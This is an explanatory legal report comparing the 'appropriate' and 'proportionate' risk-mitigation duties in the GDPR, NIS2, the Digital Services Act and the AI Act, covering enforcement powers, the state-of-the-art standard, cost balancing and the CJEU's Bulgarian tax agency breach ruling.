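# Appropriate and proportionate measures duties in GDPR, NIS2 and the Digital Services Act as precedents for AI

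## The four duties and the authorities that enforce them

Several European Union laws require companies to take "appropriate" or "proportionate" measures against a risk, and leave authorities and courts to decide afterwards whether a company did enough. Lawyers call such duties open-textured because legislators state them in general words and their content emerges case by case. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) (2016), which governs the handling of personal data, contains one on data security. The European Union's *NIS 2 Directive* (2022), known as NIS2, contains one on the cybersecurity of organisations that the economy and public services depend on. The Digital Services Act of 2022 contains one on the broad social harms that the largest online platforms can cause.

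The newest of these duties is in the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), or AI Act. Companies that develop the most capable AI models must assess and mitigate the models' systemic risks, meaning risks of widespread harm. The European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to enforce this duty only since 2 August 2026. Most evidence of how European authorities judge whether measures are adequate therefore comes from the older laws.

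### General standards and fixed rules

Legislators who want to reduce a risk can write a fixed rule or a general standard. An order to encrypt every customer database would be a rule, and both the company and an inspector could quickly check whether the company complies. An order to keep customer data appropriately secure is a standard. It is easy to write but hard to apply, because someone has to work out what it requires in each case.

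EU lawmakers relied heavily on standards for these risks partly because technology changes faster than legislation. A detailed password rule written in 2016 might look weak today, and amending an EU law can take years. The European Commission similarly describes the AI Act as "flexible and future-proof". Firms also differ. The GDPR covers dental practices as well as global social networks, and a rule strict enough for the network would be absurd for the dentist. A general duty also appeals to legislators because a company cannot meet it just by completing a checklist, and remains responsible for dangers that nobody had thought of when the law passed.

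These duties leave companies uncertain whether their safeguards are adequate. A company chooses its safeguards long before an authority judges them, and the authority often knows by then exactly what went wrong. Cautious firms may spend too much on safeguards, while others may do too little. Two national authorities may also decide similar cases differently. In the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amendment to the AI Act adopted in July 2026, EU lawmakers acknowledged part of this problem. They found that late technical standards and late national preparations had made compliance more burdensome than expected. They postponed the main requirements for high-risk AI systems, such as certain systems used in employment or law enforcement, to December 2027 and August 2028, but did not postpone the duty on the most capable models.

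In practice the laws mix the two techniques. NIS2 combines a general duty with ten subjects that every organisation's measures must at least cover, including incident handling, supply chain security and staff training. The GDPR gives examples of security measures and lets companies point to approved codes of conduct or certificates, but only as "an element" in showing compliance. According to the 2026 amendment, the AI Act's codes of practice likewise create no presumption of conformity. A company that follows a code has a good argument that it complies, but an authority can still disagree.

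### The wording of the duties

The table sets out the operative words of each duty and the considerations attached to them.

| Duty | Who bears it | Operative words | What the company must protect | Factors in the article | Is cost named? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 32 | Controllers and processors | "appropriate technical and organisational measures" | Personal data, and the rights and freedoms of individuals | State of the art; nature, scope, context and purposes of the processing; likelihood and severity of the risk | Yes |
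| NIS2, Article 21 | Essential and important entities | "appropriate and proportionate technical, operational and organisational measures" | Network and information systems, and the recipients of services | State of the art; relevant standards; exposure to risk; size of the entity; likelihood and severity of incidents | Yes |
| Digital Services Act, Article 35 | Very large online platforms and search engines | "reasonable, proportionate and effective mitigation measures" | Users and society, against systemic risks | The specific risks identified; effects of the measures on fundamental rights | No |
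| AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk | "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks"; "adequate level of cybersecurity protection" | Health, safety, security, fundamental rights and society; the model and its physical infrastructure | State of the art, for model evaluation only | No |

Under the GDPR, a controller decides why and how to process personal data, and a processor handles data on a controller's behalf. Technical and organisational measures are safeguards of every kind, from encryption and access control to training and written procedures. The state of the art is the best protection available and proven at a given time. The GDPR requires a level of security "appropriate to the risk", not perfect security. Under Article 24, a controller must be able to demonstrate that its processing complies, and must review and update its measures where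 necessary. Article 25 requires much the same balancing exercise at the design stage, when the controller is still choosing how the processing will work.

NIS2 divides the organisations it covers into essential and important entities. Essential entities are mostly large organisations in sectors such as energy, transport, banking and health. The factors for judging whether an entity's measures are proportionate resemble the GDPR's, with the addition of size, and they include the societal and economic impact of an incident. If a failure would cut off a city's water, that harm counts even when the company itself would lose little.

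The Digital Services Act moves from security to social harm. A very large online platform is one with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU that the Commission has designated as such, and the same threshold applies to search engines. Their systemic risks fall into four groups:

- the spread of illegal content
- harm to fundamental rights
- harm to elections, public debate and public security
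- harm connected with gender-based violence, public health, minors and people's well-being

Article 35 of the DSA requires measures to be "tailored to the specific systemic risks identified" in the platform's own risk assessment, so a poor assessment undermines the mitigation built on it (Hannes Snellman, *Art. 35 DSA*, a law firm's online copy of the provision). Measures must also be "effective", and one that is reasonable on paper may still fail to work. Fundamental rights limit what a platform can do to reduce risk, since deleting every doubtful post would reduce one risk by creating another. The article's general test does not mention cost, but a recital (an explanatory passage in the law's preamble) links proportionality to the provider's economic capacity.

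The same law separately requires platforms accessible to minors to take "appropriate and proportionate measures" for the privacy, safety and security of those users, according to the European Parliament's summary. This duty applies to many more platforms than the very large ones.

The EU AI Act has its own definition of systemic risk, set out in *Article 55* and the accompanying definitions. The risk must be specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models, have a significant impact on the EU market, and be able to spread at scale through products built on those models. General-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, can competently perform a wide range of tasks. The European Commission describes systemic risks more simply as risks of large-scale harm from the most advanced models of the day, or from models with an equivalent impact. The law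 presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are basic arithmetic steps. That threshold is under review, according to the European Commission's *General purpose AI obligations under AI Act*. A provider is the company that develops such a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name.

Unlike the other three provisions, Article 55 does not qualify its duty to "assess and mitigate" with a word such as "appropriate", "reasonable" or "proportionate" that would limit how much mitigation it requires. It uses "adequate" for cybersecurity and for the alternative means by which a provider must show compliance if it does not follow a code of practice or harmonised standard. The proportionality wording for the duty is in Article 56, which says that a code of practice's measures for assessing and managing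 systemic risks should be proportionate to those risks and take account of their severity and probability.

A provider that signs the Code of Practice, the EU's voluntary code of July 2025 for showing compliance, can therefore cite a text written with proportionality in mind. A provider that doesn't sign has less text to cite and would probably rely on proportionality as a general principle of EU law, which binds the Commission whenever it orders a measure or sets a fine. It is an open question how much room that principle leaves for arguments about expense.

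Lawmakers have been more explicit about adequacy elsewhere in the AI Act. The 2026 amendment prohibits certain AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, including systems that lack reasonable and adequate safeguards against a foreseeable and reproducible result of that kind. In a recital, lawmakers explained that safeguards are adequate if they match state-of-the-art measures and demonstrably prevent such output or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. This explanation does not govern Article 55, but it shows how the same legislature understood the word "adequate".

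### Enforcement powers and maximum fines

National authorities enforce the two security laws. For the two systemic-risk duties, the Commission alone has the power to decide.

| Duty | Authority | Maximum fine | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 32 | National data protection authorities | €10 million or 2% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher | National courts |
| NIS2, Article 21 | National cybersecurity authorities | Essential entities: at least €10 million or 2% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher; important entities: at least €7 million or 1.4%, whichever is higher | National courts |
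| Digital Services Act, Article 35 | European Commission | 6% of worldwide annual turnover | General Court of the EU, then the Court of Justice on points of law |
| AI Act, Article 55 | European Commission, through its AI Office | €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher | General Court of the EU, then the Court of Justice on points of law |

National data protection authorities, such as Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC), France's CNIL and Italy's Garante, enforce the GDPR. When a company operates across several countries, the authority in the country of its main EU establishment normally leads the case. This gives the Irish regulator an outsized role, because many American technology companies have their European headquarters in Dublin. Fines for security failures can exceed the 2% ceiling, because security is one of the GDPR's basic principles as well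 as the subject of Article 32, and a breach of those principles carries a maximum of €20 million or 4% of turnover.

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR in its national law after leaving the EU, and the British *Article 32 Security of processing* opens with the same words as the EU version. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) enforces it, and companies appeal to a tribunal.

NIS2 is a directive, so each member state must write the duty into its own law, with maximum fines at or above the directive's figures. Most organisations answer to the state where they are established. Cloud companies, online marketplaces and social networks answer to the state where they mainly take their decisions on cybersecurity risk, and telecoms companies answer to each state where they provide services. One incident can breach both NIS2 and the GDPR. If a data protection authority has already fined a company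 for the same conduct, cybersecurity authorities may not fine it again, though they may still impose other measures.

The EU funds the Commission's two mandates differently. Very large platforms pay an annual fee to cover the estimated cost of supervising them. The Council of the European Union (2022) and the Parliament capped this fee at 0.05% of a provider's worldwide annual net income. For the AI Act, the 2026 amendment includes a general commitment to give the AI Office adequate resources. It also makes the office solely responsible for most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. A company that develops both a model and a chatbot based on it will therefore usually answer to the AI Office for both, although the procedures and fines are separate.

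The authorities can do more than impose fines. Data protection authorities can order a company to change or stop its processing. If an essential entity ignores earlier orders, a NIS2 authority can seek to have its chief executive temporarily banned from exercising managerial functions. The Commission can require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall an AI model, which could cost a developer far more than 3% of its turnover.

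### From first warning to appeal

A data security case often begins with the company's own report. Under the GDPR, a controller must notify the authority of a personal data breach within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, where feasible, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone's rights at risk. For significant incidents, NIS2 requires an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report a month after that. Complaints from individuals and press reports can also start a case.

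Under ex ante supervision, an authority may carry out checks at any time, while under ex post supervision it needs a sign of breach first. NIS2 subjects essential entities to both, but important entities only to ex post supervision. The Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to regularly send the Commission their risk assessment results, a description of their mitigation measures and independent auditors' reports. Under the AI Act, providers must report serious incidents without undue delay, and a panel of independent scientists can alert the AI Office to a suspected systemic risk.

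The authority then gathers evidence. Its basic tool is the request for information, a formal demand for documents or answers, but it may also use inspections, interviews or audits. The AI Act also lets the Commission evaluate a model itself, with access to its source code if necessary. Under the Digital Services Act, the Commission opens formal proceedings when it suspects an infringement and has no legal deadline for finishing them.

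Before deciding, the authority tells the company its provisional view. The Commission does this by sending preliminary findings, which describe the suspected breach, and the company may reply. NIS2 authorities must take a similar step. In a cross-border GDPR case, the lead authority also sends a draft decision to the other authorities concerned. If it does not accept their objections, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, settles the dispute.

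A company facing a Commission case under the Digital Services Act can try to end it early by offering commitments, which the Commission may make legally binding. If the case instead ends against the company, the Commission issues a non-compliance decision, its final finding of a breach, which may carry a fine.

The company can then go to court. National judges hear appeals against national authorities. They can ask the Court of Justice what a word such as "appropriate" means in EU law, and they then apply the answer to the facts of the case. The General Court hears appeals against Commission decisions. It has unlimited jurisdiction over fines, so it can cancel, reduce or increase them. Under the GDPR, a person who has suffered damage can also sue the company for compensation without going through a regulator, and a civil court must then decide whether the company's security was good enough.

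## How state of the art and cost set the level of security required

The GDPR and NIS2 both name the state of the art and cost as factors, but neither defines the state of the art or fixes how much cost should count. European guidance on the state of the art draws on a 1978 German court decision about a nuclear reactor.

### The Kalkar ladder

In December 1972, German authorities granted the first construction permit for a fast breeder reactor at Kalkar. The owner of a farm within a mile of the site sued to have the permit revoked. The Atomic Energy Act allowed a licence only if the operator took every necessary precaution "in the light of existing scientific knowledge and technology". The appeal court thought that parliament should have set more concrete criteria for such a dangerous technology, and referred the question to the Federal Constitutional Court, which upheld the general wording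 in *Kalkar Case 1* (1978).

The judges described three formulas that a legislature can use to tie safety to technical progress. German lawyers picture them as a ladder, here with the least demanding at the top of the list:

- **Generally accepted rules of technology.** Authorities and courts only have to find out what most working engineers accept. This is fairly easy, but majority opinion lags behind new technology.
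- **State of the art.** A measure can qualify before it has won general recognition or proved itself in practice. Authorities and courts find it harder to establish the facts.
- **State of science and technology.** Precautions must keep pace with current scientific knowledge. The Atomic Energy Act used this formula.

All three leave authorities and courts to fill in what the legislature did not specify. The judges accepted this because they thought rigid rules would hold back technical progress and make people less safe. They also accepted some residual risk. An operator did not have to prove that an accident was impossible, but the acceptable probability had to fall as the possible harm became more serious. The GDPR and NIS2 similarly require security appropriate to the risk.

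### Where the EU term sits

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) places the EU term "state of the art" at the middle level. In a footnote to its *Guidelines 4/2019 on Article 25 Data Protection by Design and by Default* (2020), it suggested that the Kalkar decision could support an objective definition, under which the state of the art is the technology that exists in the market and is most effective in achieving the objective. The guidelines mainly concern the design duty in Article 25, but the EDPB treats the term as the same benchmark that Article 32 uses for security.

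A company therefore does not have to adopt an encryption method that exists only in a research paper. But it cannot defend an outdated product by showing that most of its competitors still use it. It has to follow technical developments, because an adequate measure may become inadequate. The EDPB applies the same test to organisational measures such as staff training and security policies.

Advocate General Giovanni Pitruzzella, who advised the EU's highest court in a case about a data breach at Bulgaria's tax agency, used broader wording. *The GDPR as a cyber risk management system* (Porcedda, 2024) quotes his reference to what "science, technique, technology and research" offer at the time. Read literally, this is closer to the most demanding rung. But according to SCL's *Advocate General says that unlawful access to personal data by third parties* (2023), he also limited the required technology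 to what was reasonably possible when the controller acted. Porcedda notes that the judges did not take up his remarks on the state of the art. The EDPB's reading is therefore not binding, but it is the one the regulators have adopted.

The most detailed attempt to apply the term comes from TeleTrusT, the German IT security association, which published the English edition of its guideline in cooperation with ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The guideline (Bartels, Barth et al., 2023) defines the state of the art much as the EDPB does and describes the life cycle of a security measure. A measure starts in research, becomes state of the art when it reaches the market, and joins the generally accepted rules as it spreads. If attackers learn to defeat it or the manufacturer stops supporting it, companies should no longer use it.

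To place a measure on the ladder, TeleTrusT's experts answer set questions about how far specialists recognise it and how well it has worked in practice. Each question has three possible answers, and the average score gives the measure's position. Other experts review each entry anonymously before a panel decides whether to include it. Many of the contributors work for companies that sell security products or services, including CrowdStrike, Hornetsecurity and secunet, so they have a commercial interest in the result. The guideline has no legal force, but Clyde & Co's *Recalibrating IT security* (2025) reports that auditors and supervisory authorities often refer to it and that TeleTrusT updated it in June 2025.

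The guideline is less clear about how much proof a new measure needs. Under its definition, a measure is state of the art from its market launch, but its criteria for evaluating products also require successful testing in practice. The same uncertainty affects AI safeguards, many of which are very new.

Both laws require organisations to take the state of the art into account, but not always to use it. A sports club with a list of members' email addresses can probably justify an older, well-tried measure. A hospital would find that much harder to justify. Either would need to know what better protection was available before deciding against it.

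### Whether cost can excuse a missing measure

Cost becomes a difficult question when the only measure that would make security appropriate to the risk is very expensive. On a strict reading, which the EDPB adopts, cost only guides the choice between measures that are each good enough. The EDPB accepts that a controller need not spend a disproportionate amount if a cheaper measure is also effective, but it treats cost as a factor in how to build in data protection, "rather than a ground to not implement it". It applies this even to old computer systems, so a company that cannot make one comply may not use it for personal data. The wording of NIS2 partly supports the strict reading, since organisations consider cost but their measures "shall ensure" a level of security appropriate to the risks.

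On the other reading, cost helps determine how much security is enough. SCL reports that Pitruzzella described a balance between the interests of the people whose data are at stake and the controller's economic interests and technological capacity. A GDPR recital refers to costs "in relation to the risks". The NIS2 recitals explain that proportionality is required to avoid "a disproportionate financial and administrative burden". German law on critical infrastructure was more explicit. In the version Bartels and colleagues describe, the effort should not be disproportionate to the consequences of a failure. A company could therefore leave a small risk in place if removing it would cost far more than the harm it would prevent.

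The Court of Justice of the European Union's 2023 judgment in the Bulgarian case, *Natsionalna agentsia za prihodite*, is compatible with both readings. According to the law reporter ICLR, national judges must first assess the likelihood and severity of the risks, then ask whether the measures suited those risks, and they consider cost only at the second step. A company therefore cannot play down a danger because the remedy is expensive. The test leaves open what a company should do if it cannot afford any sufficient measure.

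The two readings usually lead to the same result, because a company must adopt a cheap and effective safeguard under either. They diverge when adequate protection is extremely expensive. The EDPB's reading then implies that the company must change or stop what it does with the data. A retailer can do this by deleting old customer records, but an electricity network cannot shut down until it can afford better security. The balancing reading therefore seems to suit NIS2 better, especially as NIS2 makes an organisation's size a factor in proportionality. Under the GDPR, it is safer for a company to plan by the EDPB's stricter reading, because the authorities that impose the fines wrote it.

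### A worked example

In a hypothetical case with invented figures, an insurance broker has 2,000 staff and holds the contact and bank details of 500,000 customers. Staff log in from home with only a password. Multi-factor login, which asks for a second proof of identity such as a code from a phone, would cost €60 per staff member per year, or €120,000 a year in total. Rebuilding the network so that an intruder in one part could not reach the rest would cost €8 million, or €800,000 a year spread over ten years.

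The broker's security team first estimates a 10% annual chance that a stolen password will lead to a serious breach. Multi-factor login would reduce that chance to 2%.

The broker then estimates severity, leaving out its own lost business because the GDPR addresses harm to people. It values the fraud, lost time and worry at an average of €20 per customer, or €10 million if a breach exposes everyone.

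The next factor is which security methods are already available. Bartels and colleagues include both multi-factor login and separate network zones among state-of-the-art methods. NIS2 requires multi-factor login or a similar solution "where appropriate", and one of its recitals lists network segmentation (dividing a network into such zones) as basic cyber hygiene. The broker therefore can't dismiss either method as experimental. But it could get some of the benefit without rebuilding everything. Its engineers find that isolating the customer database alone would cost €400,000, or €40,000 a year over ten years.

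Finally, the broker compares costs. Expected harm in the table is the chance of a breach multiplied by €10 million.

| Safeguards | Cost per year | Chance of a serious breach per year | Expected harm per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passwords only | €0 | 10% | €1,000,000 |
| Multi-factor login | €120,000 | 2% | €200,000 |
| Multi-factor login and isolated database | €160,000 | 1.2% | €120,000 |
| Multi-factor login and rebuilt network | €920,000 | 1% | €100,000 |

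Multi-factor login prevents €800,000 of expected harm a year for €120,000. The broker would struggle to justify leaving it out, and the UK regulator has criticised its absence in real cases, including British Airways. Isolating the database is also worthwhile because it prevents a further €80,000 of harm for €40,000. Choosing the full rebuild instead would cost another €760,000 a year and prevent only €20,000 more.

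On the balancing reading, the broker can therefore decline the rebuild. On the EDPB's reading, it can also decline if multi-factor login and an isolated database already give security appropriate to the risk, but if they don't, it can't use the price of the rebuild as a defence.

Now suppose the firm holds psychiatric records instead of bank details and everything else stays the same. It values the harm from exposure at €2,000 a person, so a full breach would cause €1 billion of harm. Compared with isolating the database, the rebuild now prevents an extra €2 million of expected harm a year for the same €760,000. Even on the balancing reading, the firm should rebuild, as it should whenever the average harm exceeds €760 a person.

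Neither law prescribes this calculation, and there is no official price for the exposure of a psychiatric record. An authority could reject the firm's estimates, particularly if the firm produced them after a breach. Writing the calculation down beforehand would at least help the firm show how it chose its measures, which the GDPR requires it to do.

### What standards and certificates prove

Companies often point to a certificate as evidence of good security. One of the best known is for ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security. To get it, an organisation must identify its risks, choose safeguards, assign responsibilities and review the results. An outside auditor checks that it does.

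The certificate is good evidence that an organisation manages security systematically, but weaker evidence that a particular safeguard was adequate. The organisation itself decides which parts of its business the certificate covers and how much risk to accept, and the auditor examines only samples. A certified company may still have a forgotten server outside the certificate's scope, or an administrator's account with a weak password.

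The GDPR gives formal weight to certificates only if a data protection authority or the EDPB has approved the criteria behind them, so an ordinary ISO 27001 certificate does not qualify. Authorities must take such an approved certificate into account, but the EDPB stresses that the controller must still monitor and improve its own compliance. Other standards can help to show what the state of the art is, but the controller must still assess the risks of its own processing and check that the measures work for that processing.

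Under EU product-safety law, a product that follows an official harmonised standard is presumed to comply. The GDPR lies outside that system, as Porcedda explains, and no official catalogue lists the measures that meet the state of the art. Companies instead depend on market standards that large technology companies help to write. Porcedda expects national courts, deciding case by case, to reach inconsistent results, and proposes that member states coordinate the technical assessment at EU level.

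Standards also tend to sit on a lower rung of the Kalkar ladder. Bartels and colleagues associate standardised measures with the generally accepted rules of technology, because a measure is usually familiar by the time a standard describes it. A company that only follows the standard may therefore fall short of the state of the art. Ignoring the standard is riskier, because the company would have to explain why it left out a safeguard that most of its industry accepts.

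NIS2 gives standards and certificates a larger role. Organisations must take relevant European and international standards into account. Member states may require organisations to demonstrate compliance with particular requirements by using products, services or processes that have a European cybersecurity certificate. The Commission can impose the same obligation on categories of organisation if it finds their security insufficient. The certificate covers the product, service or process, but the organisation still has to install and run it properly. A 2024 Commission regulation sets more detailed requirements for digital infrastructure and managed IT services, and ENISA has published technical guidance on it.

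## The Bulgarian tax agency breach: a breach does not prove inadequate measures

Companies use standards and certificates to plan their security in advance, but judges assess it after a breach, when they already know that it failed. In *VB v Natsionalna agentsia za prihodite* (case C-340/21), the Bulgarian tax agency case, the Court of Justice of the European Union held on 14 December 2023 that a breach does not by itself prove that the security measures were inadequate, and that the organisation, not the victim, must prove that they were adequate. According to the law firm Goodwin's commentary, *EU Court of Justice confirms GDPR security measures can be appropriate* (2023), this was the Court's first ruling on the scope of the GDPR's security requirements.

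### The attack and the claim

On 15 July 2019, Bulgarian media reported that intruders had broken into the National Revenue Agency's IT system and that personal data from it were on the internet. The data included tax and social security information. The leak affected 6,074,140 people, according to *GDPR Enforcement in Bulgaria* (2026), a survey by the law firm CMS. Germany and Singapore temporarily suspended part of their automatic exchange of data with Bulgaria, according to the national radio BNR's *National Revenue Agency did not take enough measures to protect the personal data*.

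Several hundred people sued the agency. One of them, called VB in the court papers, asked for 1,000 leva, about €510. She feared that someone might misuse her data in the future, or might blackmail, assault or even kidnap her. She did not allege that anyone had misused her data already.

The agency produced documents to show that it had taken all necessary precautions, and argued that it could not be liable for a malicious attack by outsiders. In November 2020 the Administrative Court in Sofia dismissed the claim. It found that VB had not proved that the agency failed to adopt security measures, and that she had suffered no damage that the law compensates. VB appealed to Bulgaria's Supreme Administrative Court, arguing that the lower court had put the burden of proof on the wrong party. In May 2021 the Supreme Administrative Court asked the Court of Justice how to interpret the GDPR.

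### Why a breach is not enough

The Court of Justice read the words "appropriate to the risk" in Article 32 as setting up a system for managing risk, not eliminating it (paragraph 29). A recital supports this reading because it refers to measures to "mitigate" risks (paragraph 38). Controllers must still try to avoid every breach "in so far as it is at all possible" (paragraph 30), a demanding standard that does not require them to succeed every time.

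The judges also relied on accountability, the controller's duty to demonstrate compliance. A controller could not do so if every breach automatically proved its measures inadequate (paragraphs 32 and 34).

The judges refused to let a court find the measures inadequate because of the breach alone, "without even allowing that controller to adduce evidence to the contrary" (paragraph 31). A national court can still treat the breach as a reason to look closely at the controller's security, which the controller then has to explain.

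### How closely a court must look

The judges set out the two-step test of risks and measures and also decided how much a court should defer to the controller, which usually knows its own systems far better than a judge does. They accepted that a controller has "some discretion" in choosing its measures, but a national court must be able to evaluate that choice (paragraph 43). Without that review, they reasoned, people would lose effective protection and their right to a judicial remedy (paragraph 44).

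A court must therefore examine what the measures were, how the controller applied them and what practical effect they had on security (paragraph 46), not only how the controller intended to meet its obligations (paragraph 45). Suppose a company has a written policy of closing the accounts of departing staff, but an intruder gets in through the account of someone who left two years earlier. The policy shows what the company intended, but the court would also need to know whether anyone carried it out and whether anyone checked.

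Few judges can do this unaided for a large computer system, and the Bulgarian court asked whether an expert's report was both necessary and sufficient. The Court of Justice said that a report is not always necessary and not always sufficient. National law governs evidence, as long as it does not make EU rights excessively difficult to exercise. Always requiring a report could make them so where better evidence already exists, such as the results of a recent review by an independent authority (paragraph 62). Judges also may not automatically accept an expert's conclusion that the measures were appropriate, because they must make their own objective assessment (paragraph 63). They can still order a report when they need one, and probably will in a complicated hacking case.

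The reference to an independent authority gives regulators some influence over private claims. If a data protection authority has recently examined a company's security, claimants may be able to use the authority's findings instead of paying for an expert. The company could likewise use a favourable review in its defence.

### Who has to prove what

The Court of Justice placed the burden of proving adequate security on the controller, relying on the accountability rules in Articles 5, 24 and 32 (paragraph 52). It also reasoned that controllers have a stronger incentive to protect data if they know they will have to justify their measures (paragraph 55), and that the right to compensation would lose much of its effect if victims had to prove the measures inadequate (paragraph 56). VB had no access to the agency's server logs or security budget, so she could hardly have shown which safeguard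 was missing. The ruling removed one of the Sofia court's main grounds for dismissing her claim.

The agency's argument about outside attackers also failed. Under Article 82, a controller escapes liability only if it proves that it is "not in any way responsible" for the event that caused the damage. Legislators added the words "in any way" during drafting, and the judges inferred that the exemption must be narrow (paragraph 70). A controller is not liable for the acts of cybercriminals unless its own failure to comply made the breach possible (paragraph 71). It can also avoid paying by proving that its failure did not cause the damage (paragraph 72). If a company had weak password rules but the intruders used an unknown flaw in a supplier's software, the weak passwords might not make the company liable.

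According to Goodwin's summary, an organisation is liable only if a lack of appropriate controls caused or contributed to the breach. That is accurate if one adds that the organisation bears the burden of proof on both the controls and causation. A general exemption for outside attacks would have left little of the right to compensation. CMS reports that external hacking caused 87% of the breaches notified to the Bulgarian regulator in 2025.

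Claimants, for their part, must prove that they suffered damage. Fear that their data will be misused can be enough, and national law cannot require the harm to reach a minimum level of seriousness (paragraphs 78 and 86). But the claimant must show that the fear is real damage, and the court must check that it is well founded in the circumstances (paragraphs 84 and 85). For VB, that might depend on which of her details the attackers published.

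### How the Advocate General differed

Advocate General Pitruzzella had reached much the same conclusions in April 2023. He treated the controller's fault as presumed, as SCL reports, and did not think a breach alone proved that the measures were inappropriate.

The Advocate General thought fear had to amount to actual emotional damage to be compensable, according to Digital Watch's *Advocate General of the EU Court of Justice provides opinion on case*. Porcedda notes that the judges did not adopt his distinction between compensable harm and mere upset, and asked only whether the fear was well founded. She expects disputes about what "well founded" means. The judges also left out the balancing of interests he had described and kept closer to the wording of the regulation.

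### Later rulings on staff errors and online marketplaces

Six weeks later, in *BL v MediaMarktSaturn Hagen-Iserlohn GmbH* (2024), the same chamber of the Court of Justice of the European Union applied the rule to a mistake by a company's own staff. A customer had bought a household appliance on credit at a German electronics shop. Another customer jumped the queue at the collection counter, and staff gave him the appliance and the buyer's contract, which contained the buyer's address, employer, income and bank details. An employee recovered both within half an hour.

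The judges held that the mistake did not by itself prove inadequate measures but was "capable of indicating" them, since it might result from negligence or poor organisation (paragraph 41). A court must weigh it together with all the controller's evidence (paragraph 44). The German court had already suggested the simple precaution of sending the paperwork to the counter internally instead of handing it to customers. The shop would presumably have to explain why it had not done this.

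An employer cannot excuse a data breach simply by blaming an employee. In *Data breaches not excused by employee error* (2024), Taylor Wessing interprets the case law as requiring controllers to train and instruct their staff, so an employee's error may indicate a failure by the controller.

The customer was less successful on the question of damage. The judges ruled out compensation for a purely hypothetical risk, and nobody had read his documents before the shop got them back (paragraph 68). Latham & Watkins' *GDPR Compensation* (2024) says this tightens the Bulgarian ruling and will help companies defeat mass claims, but the firm represented the shop and has an obvious interest in that reading. The judges repeated that a well-founded fear can count as damage (paragraph 67), and the facts were unusually favourable to the shop. People whose tax records are on the open internet have a much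 stronger case.

The Court went further in *Russmedia* (case C-492/23), a Grand Chamber judgment of 2 December 2025. An unknown person had posted an advertisement that falsely presented someone as offering sexual services on a Romanian online marketplace, and the victim sued the operator (Wahl, 2026, *ECJ Strengthened Data Protection on Online Marketplaces*). The Court held that the operator was a controller of the personal data in its users' advertisements. According to the Court's press release (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2025, *Data protection*), the operator must identify advertisements containing sensitive data before publishing them. It must also verify that the advertiser is the person described or has that person's explicit consent. Under Article 32, it must take appropriate security measures to stop others from copying such advertisements and unlawfully republishing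 them elsewhere.

In the Bulgarian case, the judges left national courts to work out which measures were appropriate, but in *Russmedia* they specified some of the checks themselves. Malta's data protection authority says in *Data protection* (IDPC, 2025) that the operator must implement "appropriate technical and organisational measures" for these checks before publication. A general duty can thus come to include something close to a fixed rule. Woods (2025), a law professor, notes that some commentators think the ruling reshapes the obligations of online operators in general, while others doubt that its points apply to other situations. Sensitive data in anonymous advertisements is particularly risky, and a court could reasonably expect less checking where the risk is smaller.

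### What happened in Bulgaria

In August 2019, before the damages cases were decided, the Bulgarian regulator fined the tax agency 5.1 million leva, about €2.6 million, for failing to implement appropriate measures. The regulator's chairman, Ventsislav Karadjov, said that the agency should have done better to prevent the attack, but that the regulator had given it credit for reporting the breach and contacting those affected, according to The Sofia Globe's *Bulgaria's tax agency fined 5.1M leva for data breach*. The fine was about six times the total fines the regulator imposed from 2020 to 2025, based on CMS's annual figures.

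The agency appealed, but the Sofia Regional Court confirmed the fine in autumn 2023 (BNR, *National Revenue Agency will have to pay a EUR 2.6 million fine*, 2023). The Sofia City Administrative Court then withdrew it (BTA, *Sofia Court Withdraws National Revenue Agency Sanction for Personal Data Leakage*). According to CMS, it did so because the absolute limitation period, a final deadline for imposing a penalty whatever the merits of the case, had expired. The agency therefore avoided the largest GDPR fine in Bulgarian history without a final ruling that its security had been adequate.

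The people affected have made slow progress too. In May 2026, CMS still described most of their claims as delayed by the questions referred to the Court of Justice, though the Court had answered them more than two years earlier. CMS reports no outcome for VB's claim. Some claimants tried to sue as a group, but Bulgarian courts held that class actions are available only between legal equals, not against a public authority such as the tax agency. Anyone who wants compensation therefore has to bring an individual claim, often for a few hundred euros.

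### Who gains from the burden of proof

Claimants benefit most clearly on the question of security, where missing records count against the controller, whether it lost them or never kept any. This helps claimants much less if the likely award does not cover the cost of going to court. CMS attributes the small number of damages claims in Bulgaria partly to litigation costs, long proceedings and the lack of settled case law.

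The rule favours controllers that keep good records. A company that tested its defences, wrote down why it chose them and acted on the results has evidence to show a judge, while a small organisation with equally good security but no paperwork may lose. Porcedda sees a related difficulty in the market for security products, where buyers often cannot tell good products from bad. Most controllers buy what is on offer and must then prove that their choice was appropriate.

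Governments worry about the total cost of compensation. Ireland told the Court of Justice that compensating everyone affected by a public-sector breach would use up limited resources that could go towards better data security, among other things. Its health service had suffered a ransomware attack in 2021 and faced claims that Irish courts had paused until the Court ruled. If all 6,074,140 people in the Bulgarian leak had received the €510 that VB requested, the agency would have owed about €3.1 billion, nearly 1,200 times the fine.

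The best defence of the rule is that evidence about security is often incomplete, and one side has to bear the consequences of the gaps. The controller chose the measures and could have kept records of them, whereas the victim could do neither. Making controllers pay for every breach would spare victims this dispute, but a careful hospital would then owe as much as a careless one. A company cannot win merely by producing written policies, because the court must look at how the measures worked in practice. The rule's weakness is that a right to €510 is worth little to claimants who have no cheap way to enforce it.

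### Damages claims and fines

VB's case was about compensation, and not all of its rules apply when a regulator imposes a fine. The table compares the two kinds of case.

| | Damages claim | Administrative fine |
|---|---|---|
| Who starts it | A person who has suffered damage | A data protection authority |
| Purpose | To compensate | To punish |
| Need for damage | Essential | Not essential, but affects the amount |
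| Fault | Presumed unless the controller proves that it was not responsible | Authority must establish intention or negligence |
| Seriousness of the infringement | Does not affect the amount | Affects the amount |

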